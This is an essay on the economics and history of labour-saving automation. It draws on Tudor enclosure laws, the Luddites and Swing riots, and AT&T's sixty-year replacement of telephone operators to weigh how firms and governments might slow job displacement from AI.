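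Falk and Tsoukalas's result depends heavily on their assumption that firms choose only once. Real competitors deal with one another for years and can punish a cheat by automating as much as the cheat does. In the example, a firm that breaks an agreement among all five gains 0.039 while the others are still at 35%. Once they follow, it loses 0.039 in every later round. If the others notice cheating within one round, any firm that gives the next round at least half as much weight as the present one does better by keeping the agreement. If a round lasts a year, most healthy companies give the future at least that much weight.

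Falk and Tsoukalas reply that automation is hard to reverse and that rivals can't observe how much of it a firm is doing. The first point is weaker than it looks, because other firms can punish a cheat by automating too, without reversing anything. The second is more serious, because an agreement that nobody can check is unlikely to last. A company can shrink through attrition without announcing anything, and the layoffs that companies publicly attribute to AI are a poor guide to what AI is doing. Start-ups that use AI from their first day are a further problem, since they have no staff to protect and aren't part of the agreement.

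Restraint is easier when there are fewer firms. In the example, a monopolist would automate 35% of tasks, two firms 52.5%, five firms 63% and fifty firms 69.3%. Falk and Tsoukalas therefore expect the worst over-automation in fragmented industries such as customer support, not among dominant technology companies. However, a monopolist only takes its own losses into account. A company that dominates the market for accounting software loses almost no sales when it dismisses its own clerks, because clerks buy little of it.

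Competition law could prevent companies from agreeing among themselves to limit automation. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A pact to limit automation would tend to keep costs and prices up, so customers or the government could challenge it in court. Good intentions would be a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, although the engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe work. European law can exempt an agreement that promotes economic progress and gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, but a pact meant mainly to save jobs might not qualify.

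Employers can more safely seek limits on automation by negotiating them with a union, since American law largely exempts genuine collective bargaining from antitrust rules. They can also lobby together for a law that binds all of them. President Hoover's 1929 agreement with employers not to cut wages was looser, as the government encouraged it but it had no legal force.

### Job losses in recessions

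In a recession, the threat of punishment is a weak deterrent, because a firm that may not survive the year cares little about how rivals will treat it the year after.

Even without any agreement, firms may put off layoffs until a recession. In her IMF speech, Gopinath said that when profits are high, companies can afford to invest in automation and still keep the workers it has made less useful, but that they let those workers go in a downturn. She cited research by Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu as showing that nearly 90% of American job losses related to automation since the mid-1980s came in the first year of recessions. Their research actually found that 88% of the losses in routine occupations fell within a twelve-month window of a recession, and some of those jobs moved abroad rather than being automated. Goldman's Joseph Briggs found the same general pattern in routine jobs.

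Evidence also suggests that recessions speed up the technological change itself. In *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, Hershbein and Kahn studied American job advertisements around the financial crisis of 2008. Employers raised skill requirements more in the metropolitan areas that the recession hit hardest, and the requirements were still higher at the end of 2015. The increases coincided with more investment in equipment and were largest in routine office work, the kind most like the work AI now does. If employers had only been taking advantage of a surplus of applicants, they would probably have relaxed the requirements as the job market recovered.

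Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?* quotes Hershbein and Kahn's conclusion that such bunching makes it harder for workers to adjust, because many people's skills lose value at once. If the change were gradual, far fewer would need retraining at any one time. By the same reasoning, a firm that keeps surplus workers through a boom and dismisses them all in a slump may do more harm than one that lets them go gradually.

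The pattern may be specific to the United States. *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (Graetz and Michaels, 2017) examined the recoveries from 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011. Output recovered more slowly after the more recent recessions, but employment did not. Employment also did not recover more slowly in industries with more routine work or more exposure to robots. These results count against treating the American pattern as a general rule, though they don't directly contradict the American findings, because jobs can disappear during a recession without the later recovery being unusually slow.

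Graetz and Michaels offer two explanations for the difference, according to IZA, a German labour research institute. The United States may have adopted technology differently, or its policies and institutions may have changed. In particular, the decline of American unions may have made it easier to replace workers during recessions. Graetz and Michaels say more research is needed to decide between the two. If the union explanation is right, countries with stronger unions have some protection against a sudden wave of AI layoffs in the next recession.

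### Rivalry between states

A government can solve the firms' problem by making a rule for all of them, but it also competes with other states. Whether it would slow a technology may depend on whether it fears those states more than its own people.

*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) explains why rulers might block a technology that would make their country richer, even though they could tax the gains. New technology may enrich a ruler's opponents or create disorder, and so make the ruler more likely to lose power, which the paper calls the "political replacement effect". Nobody can credibly promise to compensate rulers after they lose power.

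Suppose, in line with their model, that a technology would raise output by 10%, and that a ruler has an 80% chance of staying in power after blocking it and a 70% chance after allowing it. If the ruler's income rises in line with output, blocking is worth 0.80 and allowing is worth 0.70 × 1.1 = 0.77, so the ruler blocks it. Now add a hostile neighbour, and suppose the chance of escaping invasion is 80% without the technology and 88% with it. Blocking is then worth 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, and allowing is worth 0.77 × 0.88, or about 0.68. The ruler now allows the technology, even though the risk of losing power at home is the same as before.

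The model also predicts that rulers will block technology when they are fairly safe as long as nothing changes, especially if they have a lot of income or privilege to lose. Completely secure rulers don't block it because it doesn't threaten them, and very insecure rulers don't because citizens would replace them if the economy didn't grow.

Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why industrialisation came early in some countries and late in others. By one estimate, Britain's industrial output per person in 1860 was eight times Russia's. British landowners were secure enough to tolerate factories, whereas the Russian and Austrian monarchies resisted even railways because they feared revolution. The Russian government changed course after losing the Crimean War, and its earlier fears proved reasonable when industrialisation helped bring about the revolution of 1905. The economic historian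 Carl Benedikt Frey similarly attributes the British government's support for machinery partly to foreign competition. Acemoglu and Robinson call their historical interpretations "necessarily speculative", and it is easy to find a story that fits a handful of countries.

It is uncertain how well the theory applies to AI. In the model, rulers block technology to protect themselves, and saving jobs is at most a side effect. Much of the new wealth from AI is also going to existing elites, so AI is less likely than factories were to create a rival class. If Turchin is right about unemployed lawyers, though, AI could threaten governments in another way. India's refusal to allow driverless cars is at least consistent with the theory, since refusing them has not yet put India at a disadvantage against a foreign rival.

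Politicians invoke the rivalry between the United States and China more often than any other. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how it became an argument against regulating AI. Vice President Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry". OpenAI told the American government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters said the ban was necessary to avoid losing to China, but it did not become law.

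Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks the argument fails. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so any advantage a country gains by dropping its rules does not last long. He also argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. OpenAI and other developers have an interest in disputing these claims.

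Abiri writes about safety rules, and the case against protecting jobs would have to be somewhat different. A law that stopped insurers from dismissing clerks would not prevent an AI company from training a better model, so the military part of the argument is a weak objection to it. The economic part is stronger, because insurers would buy less AI, leaving developers with less revenue for research, and exporters under a similar law would have higher costs than foreign competitors. Because AI spreads rapidly, a country that delays can catch up cheaply later, but its foreign competitors can use equally good AI in the meantime.

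These pressures are much weaker for work that has to be done locally than for software and back-office services. A Chinese hospital can't take patients from one in Ohio by automating its reception desk. A government could therefore slow displacement in hospitals, schools and its own offices without hurting its exports much, although taxpayers and patients would pay for the extra staff.

Rivalry also limits what a single country can do with taxes. Falk and Tsoukalas recognise that a tax on automation in one country could push the work abroad, and they suggest coordination between governments or a border charge like those proposed for carbon. Smaller countries would also find it hard to tax the profits from AI, because much of that money goes to American companies. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) points out that the United States treats foreign taxes on digital services as discrimination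 against its firms and retaliates. A country that imports its AI can tax the profits and accept the retaliation, or leave them untaxed. It could also support open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competition from these models would reduce the American companies' profits without provoking retaliation, but it would raise no money for displaced workers, and cheaper AI would give employers another reason to replace people.

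## England from the enclosure laws to the machine breakers

For about a century and a half, English governments tried to slow enclosure, a profitable change in farming, because it was driving people off the land. Later governments promoted it, and by 1812 a knitter could be hanged for breaking his employer's machine.

### The laws against enclosure

Enclosure meant fencing off land that villagers had farmed or grazed in common, so that one owner could use it. Under the Tudors, many landlords enclosed ploughland to keep sheep, because wool paid well and one shepherd could look after fields that a whole village had farmed. According to Polanyi's *The Great Transformation* (1944), the Crown struggled against the depopulation that followed from the 1490s at the latest until the 1640s. Laws forbade landlords to pull down farmhouses or turn ploughland into pasture, and royal commissioners looked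 for offenders. The Crown's motives were partly practical, since deserted villages supplied no soldiers and evicted families often turned to begging or theft.

Many landlords evaded these restrictions. John Hales, who strongly supported them, complained that enclosers had their own servants sworn onto the juries. Some landlords escaped a penalty by ploughing a single furrow across a sheep pasture. Enforcement was also politically dangerous. Lord Protector Somerset, who governed for the young Edward VI, denounced enclosure, and in 1549 Norfolk peasants rose against it. The army killed several thousand of them. Somerset's opponents accused him, with some reason, of encouraging the revolt. He lost his office and was later executed.

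By the 1630s Charles I, who was ruling without Parliament and badly needed money, was fining enclosers. Gosling's *Halting and reversing enclosure in the 1630s* reproduces a passage in which the historian W. E. Tate quotes R. H. Tawney's description of Stuart policy as "smeared with the trail of finance". Because Charles relied partly on fines for income, he had little reason to want enclosure to stop.

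Nineteenth-century historians mostly concluded that the laws had failed. One called them "utterly vain", and another took their frequent repetition as proof that they did not work. Polanyi replies that they applied the wrong test, because a law that cannot stop a change may still slow it, and the speed determines whether displaced people find other work in time. Suppose a county loses 1,000 farm jobs while its cloth trade adds 100 jobs a year. If the farm jobs disappear over five years, 500 people are still out of work at the end, but over ten years the cloth trade can absorb everyone.

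The reasoning is sound, but Polanyi does not show that the laws had this effect. He concedes that they never seem to have seriously obstructed enclosure, yet he credits the Crown with slowing it to a bearable pace, and he gives no figures. The historian J. R. Wordie later estimated that landowners enclosed about 2% of England in the sixteenth century and 24% in the seventeenth. The slow pace in the sixteenth century fits Polanyi's claim, but wool also lost much of its price advantage over grain after about 1550, which gave landlords less reason to clear villages for sheep. Much of the later enclosure was for crops, which employed more people than sheep did.

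The Civil War of the 1640s ended the Crown's policy. Landowners dominated the victorious Parliament, which had already abolished the royal courts the king relied on. In the eighteenth century Parliament began to pass large numbers of private acts that let the main owners in a parish enclose its land over their neighbours' objections. By 1914 it had passed more than 5,000 enclosure acts.

### The repeal of the machinery laws and the Luddites

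Legal limits on textile machinery lasted longer. An act of 1551 banned the gig mill, a machine that raised the nap on woollen cloth. Other Tudor laws required long apprenticeships and let magistrates set wages. These laws were rarely enforced by 1800, but they were still law when clothiers in Wiltshire and Yorkshire began to install gig mills and shearing frames. The croppers, skilled men who finished cloth by hand, hired lawyers and asked for the old laws to be enforced. Parliament instead suspended the woollen laws in 1803, renewed the suspension each year, and repealed most of the laws in 1809. It ended wage-setting by magistrates in 1813 and compulsory apprenticeship in 1814.

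Machine breaking on a large scale began in Nottinghamshire in 1811, where knitters smashed stocking frames and sent threatening letters in the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. The frame was more than two hundred years old, and the knitters objected to employers who used it to make shoddy stockings and hired untrained people to work it. In Yorkshire, by contrast, croppers attacked the new shearing frames, and crowds in Lancashire attacked steam-powered looms. A review in the Stanford Social Innovation Review cites Kevin Binfield, who edited the Luddites' writings, to criticise Carl Benedikt Frey for treating them as a movement against technology, though this criticism fits Nottinghamshire better than Yorkshire.

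The government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected counties. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and the authorities at York hanged seventeen men in January 1813. The knitters had also sought a bill to regulate their trade. The House of Commons passed a weakened version in 1812, but the House of Lords rejected it.

### The handloom weavers

The handloom weavers were a much larger group, with about 240,000 in the cotton industry at their peak in the 1820s. A cotton weaver earned more than 20 shillings a week in 1805 and only about 6 by the early 1830s. Weavers petitioned Parliament for a legal minimum wage, and some manufacturers supported them because it would have stopped lower-paying rivals from undercutting them. A proposal failed in 1808 after opposition in the Commons, and MPs voted down another in 1835.

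MPs had several reasons for refusing. In 1811, a committee on the weavers' distress held that interfering with the freedom of trade would violate principles on which general prosperity depended. Many MPs feared that higher cloth prices would drive away foreign customers. They also thought that better pay would keep people in an overcrowded trade they ought to leave.

The last argument was self-serving, but it had some merit. Britain had only about 14,000 power looms in 1820, when weavers' pay had already fallen by more than half, so machines cannot explain most of the early fall. Weaving plain cotton was easy to learn, and too many people had taken it up. A minimum wage would have helped weavers who kept their work, but it would also have made hand-woven cloth more expensive and given manufacturers another reason to buy power looms. Edmund Cartwright had patented a power loom in 1785, yet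 handlooms still outnumbered power looms in the cotton industry at the end of the 1820s. This long delay was unplanned. It happened partly because the early power looms worked badly and partly because weavers accepted less pay each year, which made it less urgent to replace them.

### Frey's explanation and its rivals

In *The Technology Trap* (2019), Frey argues that rulers once opposed machines because they feared unrest. According to FEPS's review of the book, *Automation a boon or bane for workers*, guilds opposed inventions that threatened their members' work, and the ruling class usually took their side. Countries that blocked machines stayed poor, which is the trap of the title. In Frey's account, Britain escaped because competition with other states changed its rulers' interests. A government that held back machinery now risked losing trade, and with it the means to fight wars.

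After crowds wrecked spinning machines in Lancashire in 1779, magistrates meeting at Preston resolved that the machines had caused the riots but had also greatly benefited the country. They said that destroying the machines in Britain would only move them abroad. Parliament banned the export of most textile machinery and did not fully lift the ban until 1843. By 1830 cotton goods made up about half of British exports, so a law that made cotton more expensive would have been costly for the whole country.

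Frey's explanation is incomplete because military rivalry can push a ruler either way. England also had dangerous rivals in the sixteenth century, but fear of invasion was then a reason to protect villages, because they supplied soldiers. At the start of the nineteenth century, the Austrian emperor Francis I blocked new factories in Vienna and banned imports of new technology, according to FEPS. Austria was fighting repeated wars with France in this period and mostly lost them. For rivalry to make rulers support machines, they must also believe that machines will make them stronger and not expect machines to bring them down. Acemoglu and Robinson's political replacement effect covers the second part of this condition.

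Polanyi puts more weight on who governed. In his account, the government's attitude changed after the Civil War because control passed from the Crown to the class that led in trade and industry, which the Crown's protective policies had hurt most. The Luddites had no political rights. In Oxford Martin School's *The robot revolution is here. Prepare for workers to revolt*, Frey regards this as the main difference from the present, when people threatened by machines can vote.

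Repression had also become easier. Britain had a large army because of the war with Napoleon and could spare troops for Yorkshire. Ministers could cite free-market ideas as a respectable reason to refuse petitions, though the laws against enclosure had lapsed more than a century before Adam Smith wrote. Probably no single explanation is enough. Foreign competition explains well why Parliament defended cotton machinery, but not why the government defended a machine that had little to do with exports.

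### The Swing riots

Threshing separates grain from the husk. English labourers did it by hand through the winter, when farms had little other work, and earned up to half of their winter income from it. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to destroy these machines, and the unrest spread across southern and eastern England. Labourers sent threatening letters signed "Captain Swing", burned barns and hayricks, and attacked 514 threshing machines before the end of the year.

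Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, studied how much threshing machines contributed to the riots by comparing the machines' locations with records of more than 3,000 incidents across 9,674 parishes. They located the machines through newspaper advertisements from 1800 to 1830 and official farming surveys. Riots occurred in 13.6% of parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% of parishes with one.

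That comparison could mislead. For example, farmers may have avoided machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots. Soil should not by itself make people riot, and those parishes had not been more prone to unrest before the machines spread, so the machines are the likely link.

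The size of the effect is much less certain. The simple comparison, adjusted for population and other differences, gives about 0.35 extra incidents for each recorded machine, when the average parish had 0.31 incidents. The soil method gives about 6.5. Caprettini and Voth attribute part of the gap to missing records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but the advertisements had shown machines in only 36 of them. Even so, the higher figure is hard to take literally. With an average of 0.062 recorded machines per parish, it implies about 0.40 incidents per parish (6.5 × 0.062), more than took place. The study is good evidence that labour-saving machines, and not only budget cuts or unpaid wages, can cause unrest, but it is weak evidence of how much unrest they cause.

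Besides the machines, a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium helped cause the riots. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth compared the riots to a wildfire, saying that someone will always throw a match, so the question is why the forest was dry. Enclosure had helped create the conditions for unrest. The link between machines and riots was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the land, probably because labourers there could no longer keep a cow or a few sheep on the common. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, the link was only about a third as strong as elsewhere. These comparisons, which Caprettini and Voth call suggestive, support Polanyi's view that displacement does less harm when people have other work to go to.

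Some of the local gentry gave way. Magistrates at North Walsham in Norfolk publicly advised farmers to stop using threshing machines and raise wages. The home secretary, Lord Melbourne, rebuked magistrates for such advice and told them the machines deserved the same legal protection as any other property. He was defending property and public order. Trade rivalry had little to do with it, since the Corn Laws already shielded English grain from foreign competition. Troops put down the riots, and the courts passed 252 death sentences, 19 of which were carried out. About 500 people were transported, most of them to Australia.

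The labourers may still have partly succeeded. An earlier draft of the same study, *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in areas that had seen riots. The main text of the published article omits this finding, so it should be treated with caution. If it is right, farmers near the riots avoided using machines out of fear, even though the national government had told them not to give in.

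### The Reform Act

The riots may also have changed who could vote. Before 1832 at most 3% of the English population had the vote, and most large industrial towns had no member of Parliament. In March 1831 a bill to extend the vote passed a crucial stage in the Commons by 302 votes to 301. The prime minister, Earl Grey, called an election that became a referendum on reform, and his Whig party won a solid majority.

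*Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) counts the Swing riots within ten kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. Places with more riots nearby moved further towards the Whigs and their Radical allies between the elections of 1830 and 1831. On the most cautious estimate, the riots explain about half of the national shift. Aidt and Franck also estimated the effect using travel time from the village where the riots began, because unrest spread along the roads. By that estimate, the riots explain the whole shift. They conclude that voters who saw violence first-hand supported reform to prevent something worse.

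Saiegh (2024) disputes this in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*. He traces the larger estimates to Aidt and Franck's assumption that riots had the same effect everywhere and that each extra riot added the same amount. After correcting for this, he finds no good historical support for the claim that the riots were instrumental in passing the bill or that fear of revolution moved the voters. His criticism gives reason to doubt that the riots explain everything, but it doesn't clearly show that they had no influence, since even a small effect could have mattered with a one-vote margin.

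The rioters gained little from the 1832 Reform Act. The electorate grew from 2–3% of the population to 4–6%, but the new voters owned or rented property of some value, and farm labourers still had no vote. If politicians passed the act to prevent a revolution, they did so by winning over the middle class, who might have led one. Reform also needed further pressure after the election. The House of Lords rejected the bill in the autumn of 1831 and gave way only after unrest in the industrial towns the following May.

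### Poor relief and wages

England did have a safety net. Since 1601, each parish had to support its poor from a tax on local property. UN DESA, the United Nations' economic department, notes that this system, meant for people hit by bad harvests, ended up supporting people displaced by industrial technology. From the 1790s, many parishes in the south also topped up low wages according to the price of bread and family size. In the early nineteenth century, poor relief cost roughly 2% of national income, a large sum for a government then.

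Relief reduced hardship, but it could also encourage farmers to displace workers. Suppose a farmer spends £30 each winter on hand threshing and could do it by machine for £15. The men he no longer needs cost the parish £20 in relief, split equally among ten ratepayers, including him. He saves £15 and pays only £2 of the relief, so he buys the machine, although the ratepayers as a group are £5 worse off. Some farmers, however, did use more labour than they needed. Caprettini and Voth mention one in Oxfordshire who had so many men "thrown upon him" that he had his land dug with spades instead of ploughed.

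In 1834 the reformed Parliament passed a much harsher Poor Law, which aimed to support able-bodied people only inside workhouses, where conditions were deliberately unpleasant. Taxpayers had complained about the cost of relief for years, and many politicians blamed the Swing riots on the old system. The new law reduced the protection for poor workers while handloom weavers were still losing their livelihoods. Crowds in the northern textile towns resisted it for several years, but Parliament kept it.

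Workers as a whole waited a long time to benefit from the machines. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. He called this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. Someone who started work at fifteen in 1780 would have been seventy-five by 1840. Other historians, such as Gregory Clark, think that wages began to rise earlier. War and rapid population growth also held living standards down, so the machines were not the only cause.

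Wages rose faster than output per worker in the second half of the nineteenth century. According to City Journal, Frey attributes this to the switch to steam. Early factories relied heavily on children, who had no bargaining power, but larger steam-driven machines needed skilled adults, who could demand a share of the gains. Better engines may have caused the switch, but Frey considers it equally possible that the Factory Acts of the 1830s did, by restricting child labor. In that case, laws that limited employers helped raise workers' wages.

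## The telephone company that took sixty years to replace its operators

AT&T and its regional companies, known as the Bell System, ran most of the American telephone system for much of the twentieth century. By the 1920s AT&T was the country's largest employer, and more than half of its staff were operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1889 Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine that could make the connections. AT&T did not install its first dial telephones until 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia, and it replaced its last local operators, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in 1978.

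AT&T's own records suggest that it automated slowly for reasons other than protecting jobs, though the dates alone might point to that motive. The company had little competition in most cities, so its managers could have slowed automation to protect jobs, and in theory a monopolist has some reason to restrain itself.

### Why AT&T kept its operators

Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute much of the early delay to how many other activities depended on the operator. Besides connecting calls, she timed them, wrote the billing tickets and helped callers who had the wrong number. AT&T had designed its telephones, directories and prices around her. In large cities, for example, callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave a four-digit number, but a dial could send only digits. AT&T eventually printed letters next to the digits so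 callers could dial the first three letters of the exchange's name. It also had to rewire exchanges, replace handsets and teach the public to dial.

A model of this problem shows why a firm might reject a machine that does one task well. Suppose a switching machine saves 5 cents on each activity that involves connecting calls, but a mismatch between the machine and the older methods around it costs 8 cents. Automating the switchboard alone then loses 3 cents per activity. If the firm automates the other activities too, it saves another 5 cents on each and the mismatch disappears, so it gains 10 cents, but it must pay to change everything.

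The early machines also failed to impress AT&T, which tested some in the early 1900s and found no "material savings or better service". Some of its competitors were keener. Thousands of independent telephone companies had entered the market after the original Bell patents expired in 1894. *Goodbye, Operator* (Price, 2019) reports that about 300,000 of the country's 11 million subscribers had automatic service in 1910, nearly all of them customers of independents. Bell managers preferred operators because they wanted better service, though this also preserved jobs. They thought that dialling shifted work onto the customer, and they valued an operator who knew her subscribers by name, took messages and could send for a doctor.

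AT&T changed its mind about machines when operators became a bottleneck. Each new subscriber could call every existing one, so the number of possible connections grew roughly with the square of the number of subscribers. A city with 45,000 subscribers had more than a billion. In 1917 AT&T's engineers recommended machines for large cities after comparing speed, accuracy, cost, customers' opinions and the "labor problem", which was mainly a shortage of suitable operators. They expected to need 70–80% fewer operators with machines. AT&T had partly caused the shortage by hiring from a narrow group of young women, and it employed no Black operators until after 1940.

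Price thinks rising wages during and after the First World War were probably the most important reason for the change of policy. Feigenbaum and Gross find no sign that cities with tighter labour markets switched to dial earlier. Both could be right, since a national rise in wages could have led to the programme without determining which cities switched first.

### A worked example of unplanned delay

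Even after 1919, machines paid for themselves only in larger places. Suppose a dial exchange costs $20,000 a year more than a switchboard in equipment and upkeep, and saves a tenth of a cent a year in operators' wages for each possible connection. These figures are invented, but they follow Feigenbaum and Gross's reasoning:

| | City | Small town |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Possible connections | about 50 million | about 500,000 |
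| Yearly saving on operators | $50,000 | $500 |
| Yearly cost of the machine | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Gain or loss from automating | +$30,000 | −$19,500 |

The city has ten times as many subscribers as the town, but automating it saves a hundred times as much. A company that cares only about profit automates the city at once. It keeps the town's operators until the machine's yearly cost falls below $500, which could take decades, even though nobody has decided to protect their jobs. The example exaggerates the difference, because a small exchange needs less equipment, but many Americans did live in small places (over 43% of the population was rural in 1940).

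The order in which cities switched fits this explanation. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least some dial service, compared with 79% of the next 50, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest. The independent companies were an exception. They had often automated small rural exchanges first, because it was hard to staff a switchboard there day and night. Size therefore explains the Bell System's choices better than it explains the industry's as a whole.

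The Depression and the Second World War added to the delay. In December 1929 the company's magazine, Bell Laboratories Record (1929), reported that AT&T expected more than half of its telephones to be on dial by 1934. AT&T planned few new conversions after the Depression began, and during the war the government restricted the use of copper. Goldman's Joseph Briggs found that companies tend to automate in downturns, but AT&T slowed down, probably because its machines required heavy investment and were meant to handle growth, and the country had about a million fewer telephones in 1932 than in 1927. The fall in demand is enough to explain the slowdown, though AT&T also took part in President Hoover's 1929 conference on maintaining wages.

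### Monopoly, regulation and public opinion

A settlement with the Justice Department in 1913 effectively made AT&T a regulated monopoly. Regulators set its prices so that it could earn only a limited return on its invested capital. This can weaken the incentive to cut costs, because regulators may pass the savings on to customers. But it also rewards spending on machines over spending on wages. If the permitted return is 6%, spending $1 million on switching equipment adds $60,000 a year to permitted profit, whereas spending $1 million on wages adds nothing. Newspapers reported that telephone companies often raised their rates when a city switched to dial, in one case "because of added expense of the dial system", so customers paid some of the cost.

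It is harder to say whether competition would have made AT&T faster. Feigenbaum and Gross suspect it would not, because companies sharing a city would each have had fewer subscribers to spread the cost of a machine over. AT&T's history gives this some support. Its share of American telephones was lowest in 1907, at 51%, when it still relied on operators. By 1932 its share was 79%, and about a third of its telephones were on dial. The machines had improved by then, but AT&T clearly did not use its growing market power to keep them out.

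State ownership did not produce a faster transition either. Government-run postal services operated the telephones in both Britain and Australia. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, while Australia's transition lasted from 1912 to 1991. These services may have had their own reasons to protect jobs, but the similar delays suggest that a delay like AT&T's was not unique to a private monopoly.

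Public opinion did trouble the company. Newspapers described the job losses as each city switched, and Congress held hearings at which AT&T executives faced representatives of the operators' unions. Feigenbaum and Gross list public concern among the obstacles to automation but do not estimate how much delay it caused. It can't have slowed automation much, because the share of Bell telephones on dial rose from 32% in 1930 to 60% in 1940, during the worst unemployment of the century.

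In a second study, *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities where operators had unionised by 1920 were about 9 percentage points more likely to switch by 1940 than otherwise similar cities. They doubt that unions mattered much, because company-run unions had replaced the independent ones by the early 1920s. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that AT&T delayed switching where its staff were organised. Deliberate efforts to protect jobs probably explain very little of the sixty years.

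### How an exchange replaced its operators

A local telephone company usually needed two to three years to prepare an exchange for automation. It had to obtain regulators' approval, install the equipment and distribute new telephones and directories, so the operators could see the change coming. The final changeover, when workers cut the wires to the old switchboard, took a few minutes.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1932) published staffing figures for one exchange that changed over between the 1926 and 1927 counts:

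| Year | Experienced operators | Trainee operators | Installation and maintenance men | All employees | Local calls per month (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 214 | 74 | 13 | 409 | 3.4 |
| 1926 | 244 | 35 | 13 | 452 | 3.6 |
| 1927 | 186 | 1 | 29 | 360 | 3.4 |
| 1928 | 157 | 0 | 19 | 294 | 4.2 |
| 1929 | 123 | 6 | 18 | 289 | 4.0 |
| 1930 | 120 | 4 | 25 | 273 | 4.0 |

The number of experienced operators rose by 30 before the change, because companies needed extra staff to maintain normal service while they prepared. Some of these jobs were temporary from the start. Meanwhile, the exchange almost stopped training new operators. It still needed some operators after the change, mainly for long-distance calls, which grew by more than half between 1925 and 1930.

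Attrition could have accounted for the whole reduction. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that as many as 40% of operators often resigned in a year. At that rate, 112 of the exchange's 279 operators and trainees would have left between 1926 and 1927, more than the 92 positions that disappeared. The figures don't show whether the company avoided dismissals. Attrition would have become less reliable after 1929, since people are slower to resign when other jobs are scarce.

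Some operators did lose their jobs. The US Women's Bureau surveyed 78 of them in two cities for a 1933 report, which Feigenbaum and Gross summarise. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again, some in other cities. Another 33 had found work elsewhere, including 10 in shops, 8 in offices and 7 at private switchboards. The other 27 presumably had no paid work. Many of the women had spent time unemployed and then earned less than before.

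The Women's Bureau also observed that displaced operators were a "large enough group to be of public interest", and that telephone companies therefore asked local businesses to help find them work. So public opinion led the companies to give the operators modest help, but not to slow down their replacement.

An AT&T employee wrote in the company's magazine in 1932 that operators were also moving up into supervisory, accounting and engineering roles. Some no doubt were, but the company had reason to emphasise them, and the exchange in the table had far fewer total jobs in 1930 than in 1926.

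National totals hid much of the displacement. The Bell companies employed about 144,000 operators at the end of 1930, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics calculated that they would have needed 69,421 more if each operator had still handled as many calls as in 1921. Yet the number of operators in the telephone industry rose from about 135,000 in 1920 to 182,000 in 1930, because Americans were making many more calls. Growth had the same effect in London, where automatic exchanges had not reduced the telephone staff, the British minister responsible told Parliament in March 1930, according to Hansard (1930).

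This growth made the future hard to predict. One witness warned Congress in 1940 that telephone service might be completely mechanised within a few years. In 1964 the economist Elizabeth Faulkner Baker thought the relative decline of operators might be nearly over. By Price's figures, the number of operators fell from about 342,000 at mid-century to under 250,000 in 1960 and 40,000 by 1984.

### Young women who came later

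Most operators were young, white, American-born women. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that about 14% of such women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point. If automation causes lasting unemployment among people entering the labour market, that unemployment should be visible in this group.

The two economists compared 261 small and medium-sized cities that switched to dial by 1940 with more than 2,500 that did not. They measured how employment changed after a city switched, adjusting for its population. Similar cities sometimes switched many years apart, which makes the comparison more convincing. The mill town of Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939.

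After a city switched, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50–80%, a loss of nearly 2% of all jobs held by young, white, American-born women there. Yet those who reached working age afterwards were just as likely to have jobs as those in other cities. More of them took secretarial and typing jobs, which paid about as well as operator jobs, and more took lower-paid jobs in restaurants and other food services. The economists found no evidence that young women's wages fell significantly, although wage records from the period are limited.

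Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries locally before. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as a sign that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and in places the Depression had hit hard. Feigenbaum and Gross acknowledge that the change affected a much smaller share of all jobs than AI might.

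### Operators who were already in the job

The results were worse for women who were operators when the machines arrived. Historians usually struggle to follow women from one census to the next because many changed their names when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross used amateur genealogists' family trees to trace more than 27,000 operators over ten years. They compared these women with operators in cities that had not switched, and with working women of similar age and family circumstances in the same neighbourhoods.

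Operators whose city switched were about 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later. Having been an operator normally made someone more likely to be one a decade on, and the switch reduced that effect by roughly a third. Other jobs in the telephone industry offset only about 1 point of the drop, so transfers within the company absorbed few operators in the long run. Operators who still had jobs were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations.

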